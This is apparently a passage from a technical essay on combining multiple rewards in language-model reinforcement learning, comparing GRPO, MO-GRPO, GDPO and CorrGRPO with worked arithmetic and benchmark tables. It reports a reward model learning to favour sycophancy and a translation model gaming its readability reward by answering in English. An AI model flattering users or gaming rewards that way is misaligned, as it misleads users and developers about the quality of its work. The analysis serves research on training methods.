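Williams set the weights in the weighted sum by logistic regression on human preferences. In practice, this corrects for the scores' different units, because each weight adjusts to the scale of its score. If people valued a point of accuracy and a point of clarity equally in the earlier example, the regression would give the accuracy score 5.4 times the weight of the clarity score. ArmoRM's gating network also gets the relative weights of its scores from overall comparisons.

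The weights then reflect whatever the judges liked. Sycophancy was the only principle to get a negative weight, because the preferred responses in the data were more sycophantic than the rejected ones. With separate scores, a developer can see this and make the weight zero or positive without collecting new labels. Williams found that changing the weight slightly lowered accuracy on the original dataset, as expected if its labels favor flattery.

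### How policy training can merge the scores again

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, has the policy write several responses to each prompt. It adds up the rewards for each response and computes an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes the response more or less likely. With $R_j$ for the total reward of response $j$,

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

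Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, consider two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are (0,1) and the advantages are (−0.71, 0.71). If the second response passes both tests, the totals are (0,2) but the advantages are the same, so passing two tests counts for no more than passing one. *BalCapRL* (2026) shows more generally that a response's advantage depends on its separate rewards only through their weighted sum.

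The units also matter at this step. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between each reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. With standard deviations of 2.20 for clarity and 0.41 for accuracy, the correlations are 0.98 and 0.18, so the policy learns mostly from clarity.

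The effect appeared in an experiment that trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. In one example, a Llama model trained with GRPO avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, which earned a readability score of 0.99.

MO-GRPO and GDPO both respond by normalizing each reward within the group before adding:

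$$A_j = \sum_k \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Normalizing each reward separately removes the effect of its unit and zero. Totals of (0,1) still give advantages of (−0.71, 0.71), but totals of (0,2) now give (−1.41, 1.41). GDPO also normalizes the result across the whole batch; some training runs failed to converge without this step. In GPT-4o-mini's comparisons of Japanese translations, the GRPO-trained Llama model beat the untrained one only 36% of the time, while the MO-GRPO version beat it 69% of the time.

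### Tests of GDPO

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on mathematics, programming and calling software tools. For tool calling, they rewarded correctness and format. For mathematics, they rewarded correct answers and staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives percentages, and the mathematics results are on the AIME competition.

| Model and measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool-calling accuracy | 30.2 | 32.8 |
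| Qwen2.5 1.5B, correct format | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, tool-calling accuracy | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, correct format | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME accuracy | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, over the length limit | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME accuracy | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, over the length limit | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs. Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO kept more responses within the length limit than GRPO in all 15 cases, and was more accurate in 10 and tied in one. The untrained DeepSeek models scored 29.8% and 55.4% on AIME, slightly higher than either trained version, but most of their responses went over the limit. With three rewards for programming, GDPO solved about as many problems as GRPO and produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

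Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also distinguishes (0,1) from (0,2), but the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way never produced the correct format on tool calling.

A later comparison found less benefit from GDPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of model on seven programming rewards. The average scores of GDPO and GRPO differed by at most 0.2 points at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO led by 48.9 to 47.3 at 7 billion parameters. Their method, CorrGRPO, scored higher than both at every size. It keeps GRPO's summed reward and changes only the number that divides it, so two responses to the same prompt with equal totals still get equal advantages. At least on these tasks, the size of the updates may matter more than keeping the rewards distinct.

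### What normalization loses

GDPO still gives each response a single advantage, so conflicting rewards can cancel. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses whose rewards are (1,1,0) on one criterion and (0,0,1) on the other. Each response totals 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. Contrary to the paper's claim, GDPO's are zero too, because the normalized rewards, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), add up to zero for each response. The same happens with any two pass-or-fail rewards if every response passes exactly one test.

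Normalizing the sum of rewards can also exaggerate small differences when the rewards conflict and the totals are nearly equal. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that negative covariance between rewards can shrink GRPO's denominator toward zero and turn noise into large advantages. If two responses score (3, 1) and (1, 3.01) on accuracy and clarity, their totals differ by only 0.01, but GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, while GDPO gives both zero.

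GDPO would also give both responses zero if the first were ahead by 10 on accuracy and behind by 0.1 on clarity. With two responses, normalization turns every gap into 1.41. Larger groups keep some information about relative gaps within the group, but a prompt whose safety scores differ by 0.01 still has as much influence as one whose scores differ by 10. Whitfill and Slocum found this problem with ordinal data, but here it arises even if the original scores were cardinal. Dividing by one standard deviation estimated over many prompts would preserve the differences in gap size.

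Even after normalization, a weight may not control how much a criterion influences the policy. In the mathematics experiments, staying within the length limit was much easier than solving the problem, and halving the weight on length barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit on AIME. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. This condition works because correctness is clearly defined. With a learned accuracy score, the developer would need a meaningful threshold, which comparisons alone do not provide.
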